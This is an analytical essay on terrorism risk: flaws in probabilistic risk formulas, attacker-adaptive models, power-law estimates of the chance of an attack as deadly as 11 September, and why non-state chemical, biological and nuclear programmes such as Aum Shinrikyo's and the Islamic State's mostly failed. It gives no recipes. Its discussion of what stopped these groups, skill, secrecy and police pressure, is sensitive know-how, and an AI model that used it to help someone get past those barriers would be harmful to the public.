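For both groups, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because the skilled attackers have nearly always used it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that A is the more likely to succeed and spend the budget on stopping it. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

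The attacker may also learn something after the defender has finished the analysis. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between two plans, A and B. Both sides know that A has a 30 per cent chance of working and B a 60 per cent chance, and that either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000.

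The formula favours heavy preparation for B, because an attacker who knows only these odds will choose B. That preparation saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and will fall back on A if it won't, heavy preparation for B still saves 540,000, but light preparation for both now saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The defender's best choice has therefore changed, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan.

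In Brown and Cox's third version, the attacker can research both plans and gives up if neither will work. This lowers the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent, but it raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 per cent, because every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender, but on their own figures the defender is worse off, with more deaths despite fewer attacks.

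Publishing an estimate can also change the risk it measures. If attackers read a ranking of likely attacks and avoid the top entries because they expect defences there, the ranking becomes wrong. If they instead take it as advice on what works, even a random list would come true. Both effects require attackers to see the ranking, which governments can keep secret, so they matter less in practice than attackers' responses to visible guards and barriers.

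### The defence of the formula

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). As Brown and Cox quote them, they called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern a terrorist, a storm or a machine.

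After Brown and Cox criticised this position, Ezell replied in a letter that they had only repackaged limitations his own paper had already identified. He said intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack, and that toy examples could not show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They added that one counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim.

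That is true of a claim that the formula always ranks defences correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had called it a useful first indicator, and a useful indicator can sometimes be wrong. To refute them, Brown and Cox would have had to show that the formula often misleads in real decisions, which their invented cases cannot do. Ezell, however, had no record of successful predictions to cite. The second National Research Council committee had found that the validity of DHS's methods had been tested only for natural disasters.

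The two sides also argued about whether experts can forecast attacks at all. Brown and Cox said that expert forecasts of what other nations, fighters and political leaders will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. That finding is strong evidence against trusting experts in general, but weaker evidence about analysts who have secret information on a particular group.

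Ezell pointed to a crisis-warning system at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose standards required 80 per cent accuracy. In reply, Brown and Cox cited an evaluation of the same system. The evaluators had found that a naive model, which mostly assumed current conditions would continue, could nearly meet that standard while missing every new outbreak of conflict. This is a serious problem for any forecast of rare attacks, because a forecaster who predicts "no attack" every day will almost always be right.

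### Defender–attacker–defender models

The critics' main alternative is to model the attacker's choice. In 2010 Gregory Parnell and two colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, published a bioterrorism model of this kind in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It has three stages:

1. The defender chooses investments, such as detectors or stocks of medicine.
2. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack.
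3. The defender limits the damage with whatever it bought in the first stage.

In such a model, chance can still determine whether the attackers obtain what they need and how much harm follows. But the attacker's choices are treated as decisions rather than random events, and the analyst solves the problem backwards. For each combination of investment and attack, the analyst works out the best response and the damage that remains. Assuming that the attacker will pick the most damaging attack against each investment, the analyst then chooses the investment that leaves the least damage in this worst case.

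In the invented example below, a defender faces three possible attacks and can afford either a treatment that works against one of them or earlier detection that halves the deaths from all three. The figures are expected deaths after the defender's best response. Experts who use fixed probabilities put the chances of the three attacks at 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

| Investment | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | At the experts' fixed probabilities | If the attacker picks the worst |
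|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Treatment for attack 1 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 290 | 600 |
| Earlier detection | 500 | 300 | 150 | 425 | 500 |

The treatment looks better than detection if the probabilities are fixed, but worse if the attacker adapts. Parnell made the same point about real assessments in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), saying that modelling an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

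The model can also show when secrecy helps the defender. If the defender buys the treatment and keeps it secret, the attacker will still choose attack 1, and 200 people will die instead of 600. Hiding the detection system would achieve nothing, since attack 1 remains the worst either way. The National Academies' chapter gives the general rule that a capability is worth hiding if it would change the attacker's order of preference. However, large investments are hard to hide, and a secret defence cannot deter attackers.

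### What the models assume about the attacker

These models assume that the attacker can see the defences, can work out the damage from each attack, and wants to maximise the same harm that the defender wants to minimise. Few real attackers fit this description. Some want publicity or revenge on a particular target, and many misjudge what they can do.

The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. If the attacker is confused or has a different goal, the damage should be no worse than the model's figure, provided the analyst has listed the right attacks and estimated their damage correctly. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, which presents a model from the Naval Postgraduate School, therefore calls its approach prescriptive, meaning that it recommends investments and does not try to predict what terrorists will do.

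But a defender who always prepares for the most damaging attack on the list may spend the whole budget on one that no group is attempting, while more ordinary attacks continue. This approach also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list.

Adversarial risk analysis tries to avoid this by treating the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops the assumption of common knowledge, which is that each side knows the other's options and goals and knows that the other knows its own. The analyst simulates many possible attackers with different goals and information, and records what each would choose. The share of simulated attackers who choose an option is the forecast probability of that option, and the defender picks the best response to the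 forecast.

Researchers have applied the method to problems including piracy, cyber security and roadside bombs. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) notes that it takes considerable computing power, because the analyst has to simulate the attacker's problem before solving the defender's. The analyst also has to guess how the attackers' goals are distributed, a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. That guess is easier to examine than a bare probability of attack, because the analyst has to write down assumptions about what the attackers want and know.

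### Ranking, comparing defences and estimating probability

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is a tolerable way to rank dangers when attackers are unlikely to switch targets, for example because they have a grudge against one place. If attackers can choose freely, a ranking based on past attacks can become wrong as soon as defenders act on it. This problem affects estimates of vulnerability and consequence less, and Parnell and his colleagues at West Point still wanted probabilistic analysis for both.

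Defender–attacker–defender models are most useful for comparing defences. The simple formula can also compare them if the defence works wherever the attackers strike. For example, the stair lighting and evacuation drills at the World Trade Center were useful after a bomb, a fire or a plane crash, so an attacker could not make them worthless by switching from one to another. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of resilience over trying to guess where the risk is greatest. Its benefits are limited, though, because better stairs in one building don't help the people in the next.

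None of these methods can provide a reliable absolute probability of attack. Most defender–attacker–defender models assume that someone will attack, and the 2008 committee told DHS to delete the stage of its event tree that estimated how often terrorists would attempt an attack. But it also insisted that decision makers need some sense of how large the probabilities are, which is hard to provide without that stage. Adversarial risk analysis can produce a figure, but only by using an attempt rate from outside the model, and the main evidence for that rate is the record of past attempts.

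## What does the record of past attacks say about the chance of a very large one?

The record of past attacks suggests that an attack as deadly as 11 September was unlikely in any one year but not a freak event. It doesn't give a reliable probability. The best-known study estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one such attack worldwide between 1968 and 2007, but critics who fitted a different curve to the same data could get a figure close to zero.

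Both sides had to estimate the chance of a huge attack from the sizes of smaller ones, because only one attack in the data was that deadly. The answer therefore depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

### Heavy tails and the power law

The death tolls of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. City populations have one too, whereas human heights cluster around the average. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) point out that the 600 largest American cities had an average population of about 166,000 in 2000, while New York had 8 million. If city sizes followed a bell curve, the largest of the 600 would have had only about 780,000 people.

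The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. Among attacks that kill at least m people, the chance that a given attack kills at least x is:

P(at least x deaths) = (x / m)^(1 − α)

The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. If α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least 10 (10 to the power of 1.4), and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again.

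If each attack has a chance q of reaching some size, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks reaches it is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

If only one attack in a thousand reaches a given size, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand attacks will reach it.

In 2005, the computer scientists Aaron Clauset and Maxwell Young reported that the severity of terrorist attacks followed a power law. Their paper, *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, covered 7,088 attacks between 1968 and 2004 that killed or injured at least one person. The exponent was close to 2, and the largest attacks fell roughly on the curve that fit the smaller ones. Attacks in the seven big industrial democracies were less common than elsewhere, but their severity had a heavier tail. Clauset and Young had no firm explanation, but suggested that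 small groups in industrial countries might have access to more destructive means.

### How likely was an attack as deadly as 11 September?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed 11 September from the data and estimated the probability of an attack of that size from the remaining attacks. They used 2,749 deaths as the size, the toll in New York, because the database lists the attacks on New York, the Pentagon and Pennsylvania separately. The next-deadliest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

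Anyone can check the simplest version of their estimate with a calculator. In the data, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people, and the exponent for those attacks was 2.4.

- Chance that one such attack kills at least 2,749 people: (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600
- Expected number among 994 attacks: 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38
- Chance of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32

The paper's appendix gives the same answer, 32 per cent. But Clauset and Woodard put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.1 either way. An exponent of 2.3 would raise the estimate to 49 per cent, and one of 2.5 would lower it to 20 per cent.

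To allow for this uncertainty, they used a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws attacks at random from the real list until it has a new list of the same length, in which some attacks appear several times and others not at all. It fits a curve to the new list, calculates the chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread shows how much the estimate depends on which attacks happened to occur.

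Clauset and Woodard also tried two curves that fall faster than a power law at extreme sizes, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. The data could not rule out any of the three.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law with its starting point re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
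| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four estimates are far above 1 per cent, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called the attack statistically unlikely. The estimate from a second database was 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent.

They also got 48 per cent using only the attacks before 1998, nearly all of them international. An analyst with this method could therefore have worked out in 1998 that an attack killing thousands was a serious possibility. But nothing in the calculation would have indicated airliners, al-Qaeda or New York, so it could not have helped anyone decide what to defend or which signs to look for.

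Clauset and Woodard put 11 September back into the data to forecast 2012 to 2021, and considered three possible rates of terrorism. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was 4 to 12 per cent, depending on the curve they used. With 2,000 a year, roughly their figure for 2007, it was 19 to 46 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. No attack that large happened in those years, but this was the most likely outcome at both of the lower rates, so it is hardly a test of the method.

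### What the critics disputed

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the study with six comments, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several questioned the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

Schoenberg (2013) expected terrorist attacks to cluster, though perhaps less than earthquakes and their aftershocks. Clustering can change the chance of a very large attack even if the average number of attacks stays the same. If very large attacks always came in pairs, an expected number of 0.38 would mean only a 17 per cent chance of seeing any, because disasters would be less frequent but each would consist of two attacks.

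Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, built a model in which one extreme event makes others more likely soon afterwards. They fitted it to worldwide terrorism deaths per day from 1968 and tested it on the last five years of the data, which ended in 2009. On the worst day of the test period, deaths exceeded their threshold for an extreme day by 484. This was inside the model's 90 per cent interval, but that interval was very wide, from 194 to 2,464. The tail was still heavy after they allowed for this clustering of extreme events.

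Changing conditions are a bigger problem for forecasts. The number of deadly attacks in Clauset and Woodard's database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mohler (2013) attributed the range of their forecasts, from 4 to 94 per cent, mostly to uncertainty about how many attacks there would be. His model of attack rates supported the middle scenario.

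White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how badly a past rate can mislead. A forecaster using the record in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, but assassins killed three presidents by 1901. Projecting that new rate forward in 1902 would have given about five in the twentieth century, but assassins killed only one more president.

Gill (2013) thought the data probably covered two or more eras of terrorism. He also objected that the data mostly leave out attacks that attackers cancelled or governments foiled. Clauset and Woodard accept that their estimates assume prevention stays at past levels. If police become better or worse at stopping large plots, the curve fitted to past attacks will no longer apply.

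The most damaging criticism concerns the choice of curve. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible one, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the same attacks. Using attacks with more than 10 deaths, they estimated a 9 per cent chance of one as deadly as 11 September. The estimate fell to 1 per cent with a threshold of 50 deaths, and to practically zero with a threshold of 100. They doubted that hundreds of much smaller attacks were comparable to 11 September, and likened the problem to forecasting tropical storms from records of thunderstorms.

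Mohler found something similar for bombings. Clauset and Woodard's power law gave a 37 per cent chance of a bombing that deadly, but Mohler got about 4 per cent when he fitted a separate curve to bombings with at least 80 deaths. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated attacks whose true probabilities they knew. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

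These results are good evidence that Clauset and Woodard's intervals are too narrow, but weaker evidence that the true chance was near zero. Apart from 11 September, only 33 attacks in the data killed more than 100 people, and a curve fitted to so few points can easily change shape. Leaving out the largest attack is a fair way to test whether it was an outlier, but a forecaster who leaves it out will underestimate the danger. If 11 September came from a different process, as the comparison with storms implies, then the smaller attacks can't be used to estimate its probability.

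Clauset and Woodard conceded in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) that statisticians have no clear way to choose between curves that start at different sizes. They preferred simple curves because flexible ones can fit chance patterns in a small sample. They also favoured the power law because researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce it. In one, from Clauset and Young's paper, potential attacks become more numerous with size but less likely to succeed. These mechanisms give the power law only modest support, since nobody has established which of them, if any, is right.

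### Attacks larger than any on record

All these curves extend past the largest known attack, and the power law extends far past it. Mohler calculated that with an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5 per cent chance that the deadliest of about 1,000 severe attacks kills more than 12,000 people, and a 1 per cent chance that it kills more than 37,000. With an exponent of 2.2, those death tolls rise to 37,000 and 130,000. He asked whether an attack with knives or guns could kill that many. If it could not, the curve for those weapons must bend downwards somewhere, and the data may not show where.

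The curve could also be too low. A new weapon might allow an attack that no bomb or gun could achieve, and records of bombings would give no sign of it. Clauset and Woodard estimated only a 2 per cent chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as 11 September in the 40 years they studied, mainly because such attacks had been so rare. Their estimate is based on groups that had mostly failed to use these weapons well, so it is a poor guide to what a group that succeeds could do.

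Power-law estimates are therefore most useful for attacks with hundreds or a few thousand deaths by familiar means.

### Was 11 September an outlier?

In *Harbinger or aberration?* (2002), the political scientist John Mueller suggested that the September 11 attacks might prove to be an exception, and he developed the argument in *Blip or Step Function?* (2003). By his count, fewer than 20 terrorist attacks in the twentieth century had killed as many as 100 people, and none had killed more than 400. He listed other shocks that people had wrongly expected to begin a pattern, including the Korean War and the 1995 gas attack on the Tokyo subway. He acknowledged that he could argue for this view but not prove it.

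Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University who worked for the 9/11 Commission, largely agrees. In his chapter for Clarke and Broekaert, he lists five mistakes that officials and analysts made after 11 September, the first of which was to treat the attacks as a sign of worse to come. Jihadists later attacked Madrid, London, Paris and other Western cities, but none of these attacks came close to the scale of 11 September. The deadliest jihadist attack in the United States since then, at the Pulse nightclub in Florida in 2016, killed 49 people.

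Mueller and Byman disagree with Clauset and Woodard less than the word "outlier" suggests. Clauset and Woodard asked whether the process behind smaller attacks could also have produced the 11 September attack, while Mueller asked whether attacks like it would become common. If the chance of one is 35 per cent over 40 years, most 40-year periods will contain none, so the attack could fit the curve and still be a poor guide to the next few decades.

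The attack of 7 October 2023 counts against Mueller's stronger claims. In a later essay, Mueller called 11 September an "extreme outlier" and wrote that scarcely any terrorist act before or since had done even a tenth as much damage. Hamas and its allies killed about 40 per cent as many people in the October attack as al-Qaeda did on 11 September. The largest attack on record now looks less isolated, although Hamas governed territory next to its target and had far more fighters than al-Qaeda sent to the United States.

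The second mistake Byman identifies is underrating counterterrorism, and he says he made it too. After 2001, intelligence services around the world worked together to disrupt jihadists' travel, fundraising and planning. The United States overthrew the Taliban government in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had trained perhaps 10,000 volunteers, and drone strikes later forced the group's leaders to hide and avoid communicating. Officials saw each new plot as proof of the danger, but the foiled plots also showed that the defences could work.

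Reason's *Could the CIA and FBI Have Stopped 9/11?* suggests instead that there may have been few such attacks to prevent. Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (2012) looked at 50 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States and concluded that the terrorists were mostly not very capable.

If 11 September was a fluke, few attacks like it would have followed even with weaker defences, but if the defences prevented several, it was less of a fluke than it looks. Byman's best evidence is al-Qaeda's 2006 plan to bomb seven transatlantic flights, which he thinks could have killed as many people as 11 September. One plot is not enough to estimate how many others would have succeeded, but it shows that people were still attempting such attacks.

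The distinction matters because a danger that is low only because of sustained pressure can rise again when the pressure eases. In Georgetown SFS's *25 years after September 11, terrorism scholars reflect*, a 2026 interview with Byman and his colleague Bruce Hoffman, Hoffman said that the loss of experienced analysts and agents was weakening American counterterrorism.

### How the famous forecasts turned out

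Many of the best-known forecasts of disaster were wrong. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that nuclear bombs would go off somewhere within ten years at most, and added, "That is the certainty." Because he had called it certain, one decade without such an explosion was enough to prove him wrong.

In 2004 Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, put the chance that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb in the United States within ten years at better than 50 per cent. They did not, but his forecast is harder to score because a forecast of just over 50 per cent should fail almost half the time. A sceptic who had put the chance at 5 per cent would have thought a decade without an attack 95 per cent likely, compared with about 50 per cent for Allison, so the outcome favours the sceptic by roughly two to one. That is a reason to trust Allison's estimate less,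 but it is far from proof that the danger was small.

The British astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. No bioterrorist attack came near that toll. Rees was right if the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident rather than natural spread from animals, but investigators still disagree about its origin. Because the bet covered accidents as well as attacks, it is a poor test of how well people can forecast terrorism.

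Hoffman admits that after 2001 he wrongly expected another attack to come soon and al-Qaeda to be gone within a few years. Experts have also underestimated the danger. Byman says that before 11 September he expected the next big attack to be overseas and to kill hundreds of people, not thousands.

Mueller argues that forecasters have an incentive to be gloomy. If they wrongly predict disaster, they can say the warning helped prevent it, but they have no such excuse if they wrongly play down a danger. This is plausible, but a few famous failures can't show how accurate experts are in general, because people remember the dramatic forecasts. A fair test would need a full list of forecasts, each with a probability and a deadline.

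### How little a quiet period proves

No terrorist attack has killed as many people as 11 September in the 25 years since. If an attack that deadly has the same chance p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of 25 years without one is (1 − p)^25.

| Annual chance of an attack | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |

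If the annual chance of a very large attack were 3 per cent, the chance of 25 years without one would be nearly 50 per cent. The annual chance would have to exceed about 11 per cent to bring that below 5 per cent. Even the highest of Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for their middle scenario, 46 per cent a decade, is about 6 per cent a year, which would leave a 21 per cent chance of 25 years without an attack.

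Years without a very large attack are still some evidence that the annual chance of one is low. Suppose an analyst in 2001 thought annual chances of 1 per cent and 5 per cent were equally plausible. After 25 years without such an attack, the analyst should be about 74 per cent confident in the lower figure. Reaching 98 per cent confidence would take a century without one.

Very large wars illustrate the same problem. Fifty-eight years after the Second World War ended, Mueller cited the absence of a third as an example of a false alarm. But according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the average gap between wars with more than 10 million casualties is about 102 years, and individual gaps differ from that figure by an average of 144 years. With gaps so long and irregular, 58 years of peace between the great powers was weak evidence that the danger had passed.

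The calculation for terrorism also assumes that nothing important has changed. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* reports that most people behind recent mass violence in the United States are citizens who belong to no organisation and often come from online communities fascinated by violence. Their attacks kill far fewer people than al-Qaeda's did. But the record of the past 25 years covers only the tools such people had, so it is a poor guide to attacks with tools that became available only recently.

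## Why have chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by non-state actors killed so few people?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks by non-state actors have killed few people mainly because the groups that wanted such weapons lacked the practical skill to make them work, and most other attackers were content with guns and bombs. Police and armies also interrupted some programmes. Easy access to expert advice would weaken some of these barriers but not others.

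The four best-known cases together caused about 30 confirmed deaths from chemical or biological agents, fewer than the 49 people a single gunman killed at the Pulse nightclub in 2016. No non-state actor has set off a nuclear weapon or killed large numbers of people with radioactive material, although several public figures had predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019).

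### Four cases compared

| | People and money | Skill | Time | Deaths from the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 10,000 members in Japan; about $10 million on biological weapons alone | Young scientists and engineers, a doctor, a virologist | 1990 to 1995 | About 20, all from a nerve agent |
| Anthrax letters | One man, according to the FBI | Career specialist | Autumn 2001 | 5 |
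| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan | Support from the group's leaders; total spending unknown | A few trained scientists | Late 1990s to 2001 | None |
| Islamic State | About 30,000 fighters; over $1 million a month for weapons of all kinds | Staff and laboratories at a captured university | 2014 to 2017 | A handful confirmed |

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, at first predicted the end of the world and later tried to hasten it, apparently because the cult had spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive discovered so far among non-state actors. The cult released what it hoped were deadly biological agents on several occasions, but apparently harmed nobody.

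Aum Shinrikyo was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. In 1994 it tried to kill the judges hearing a lawsuit against it in the city of Matsumoto, but killed eight of their neighbours instead. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*.

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on defences against biological weapons, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

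Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States, and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda also met Pakistani nuclear scientists. The American invasion ended this work before it produced a usable weapon.

The Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and used Mosul University for weapons research. A United Nations investigator called its chemical programme "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far", according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, by Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), counted possibly 37 chemical attacks, while IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) counted 76 incidents. Deaths don't capture all the harm, as UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the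 group's crimes in Iraq, identified about 3,000 potential victims and witnesses of its chemical attacks.

### Skill that is hard to write down

A lack of tacit knowledge best explains the failures with biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Aum. She found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success, because people also had to learn from one another and solve problems together.

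Her 2014 book of the same name describes how hard this was even for governments. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years, but its work on engineered pathogens, the main aim of the last two decades, never got past the exploratory stage. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and ended up with a small arsenal. But these examples probably overstate the barrier for terrorists, because armies demand reliable weapons and a terrorist might accept one that usually fails.

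The most detailed evidence on Aum comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, according to CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published it. The leaders, some of whom were on death row, were describing events from more than a decade earlier and may have had reasons to play down their part. But nobody had questioned them about the biological programme in such detail before.

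Danzig thought biological work needed "a hands-on feel" that the cult's chief biologist, who had trained in a neighbouring field, lacked. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a properly trained chemist could more easily work from written instructions. As a rule of thumb, his team estimated that terrorists need days to make conventional bombs, weeks to make chemical weapons, months for biological ones and years for nuclear ones.

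Aum itself was much slower than that. It was already building chemical weapons facilities in 1990 but did not kill anyone with sarin until 1994. Later that year it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. The cult found chemistry easier than biology, but its leaders evidently knew they lacked enough skill in both.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, his case strongly supports this explanation, because one experienced specialist did what a cult with thousands of members and plenty of money could not. But Ivins also had authorised access to a secure laboratory, so we cannot tell how much of his success came from skill and how much from the materials and equipment around him.

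### Secrecy and bad management

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes the shortage of skill worse. People in a covert programme cannot discuss their failures with outsiders. If the group splits up its work to avoid detection, they often cannot discuss them with colleagues either, which makes it harder for them to learn.

Aum had this problem, and its members also feared their leader, Asahara. About a dozen senior members did much of the important work, so few people knew the secret, but they exaggerated their progress to please him. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that harsh punishment for failure led members to report false results. Leaders who receive false reports may spend years on a project that is not working.

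Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, the same secrecy and the same risk of police attention, but only the chemical programme killed anyone. Bad management therefore can't be the whole explanation. The most likely reason for the difference is that the biological work took more skill, although the two programmes also had different staff.

Bleek thinks so many things went wrong with the biological programme that fixing any one of them would probably not have saved it. This makes tools that help with only a single step less worrying. But he also thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent.

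Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, called al-Qaeda's programme "highly compartmentalized" and professional, meaning that it was dangerous. This secrecy certainly made the programme harder for spies to penetrate, but on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account it would also have slowed the scientists down.

### Pressure from police and armies

Japanese police disrupted Aum's weapons programmes without knowing they existed. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. Danzig's team called the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

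The police missed a better chance in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

Even pressure that only delays a group is useful. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but a player who keeps going will eventually reach a loaded one. Suppose a group has a 5 per cent chance of success in each year of work on a weapon. Over ten undisturbed years, it would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If scares and arrests stopped its work for half of that time, the chance would fall to 23 per cent.

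*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) attributes al-Qaeda's failure to attack the United States with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons mainly to outside pressure. Sara Harmouch, a counterterrorism consultant, says the group had both the ambition and the technical ability, but that the Americans and their allies stopped it by destroying its laboratories, breaking up plots, and killing or capturing the people with the right skills. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who thinks American intelligence may have prevented al-Qaeda from getting a Pakistani nuclear weapon.

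Morell is judging the work of his own agency, and Harmouch's article also contains evidence against her own argument. She writes that al-Qaeda's anthrax project had not produced a usable weapon before the invasion, and she compares this with the gaps in Aum's abilities. The project may well have needed only more time, but al-Qaeda had a safe haven in Afghanistan for five years before 2001, so pressure alone does not explain why it had made so little progress by then.

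This explanation fits the Islamic State less well. The group had no police to fear in its own territory, where it taxed a population larger than New York City's. Fighting several armies under American bombardment must have made research difficult. Even so, it had more money, people and freedom than any other group in the table, but its chemical weapons killed very few people.

More broadly, Harmouch argues that the pressure on al-Qaeda has eased. The UN reported in 2024 that the group had up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan, and American officials admit that they collect less intelligence there than before the withdrawal. In 2022 and 2023 al-Qaeda published several books and documents by senior figures urging followers to acquire these weapons. In one, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader who died in 2020, wrote of "significant strides" in nuclear research.

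These publications are good evidence of al-Qaeda's aims but poor evidence of its capabilities. In November 2001, for example, bin Laden falsely told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Harmouch concedes that direct evidence of current work on chemical or biological weapons is limited. She is right, though, that a lack of evidence is less reassuring when fewer people are looking for it. Her case for rebuilding intelligence on al-Qaeda is therefore stronger than her suggestion that the group may have advanced further than most people assume.

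### Who wants such weapons?

Most violent groups have never tried to build CBRN weapons, and a 2024 study of the strategic logic of bioterrorism offers a reason. It divides the aims of extremists who might use biological weapons into four kinds:

- **mobilisation:** winning supporters
- **intimidation:** frightening people into doing what the group wants
- **attrition:** wearing an enemy down
- **annihilation:** destroying it

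For the first two aims, biological weapons are a poor substitute for conventional ones, because they are harder to get and use and are likely to turn the public against a group that uses them. Extremists who aim for attrition or annihilation have more reason to pursue biological weapons, especially as the technical barriers fall.

Aum and al-Qaeda fit this theory well. Aum wanted to bring on the apocalypse, and Harmouch describes al-Qaeda's interest in CBRN weapons as part of a strategy to exhaust its enemies. But groups do not always follow the incentives the theory describes, and the Islamic State fits it less well. It also worked on a biological weapon for use in Europe, which Harmouch attributes to a wish to intimidate, an aim for which such weapons are supposed to be a bad choice.

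Binder and colleagues found that the Islamic State seemed to have little confidence that chemical weapons would advance its strategy. The group showed off many other atrocities in its propaganda but appeared not to mention chemical weapons. The researchers acknowledge that confirming this would take secret intelligence or a large collection of the group's own records. If they are right, the low death toll partly reflects the group's lack of interest in chemical weapons.

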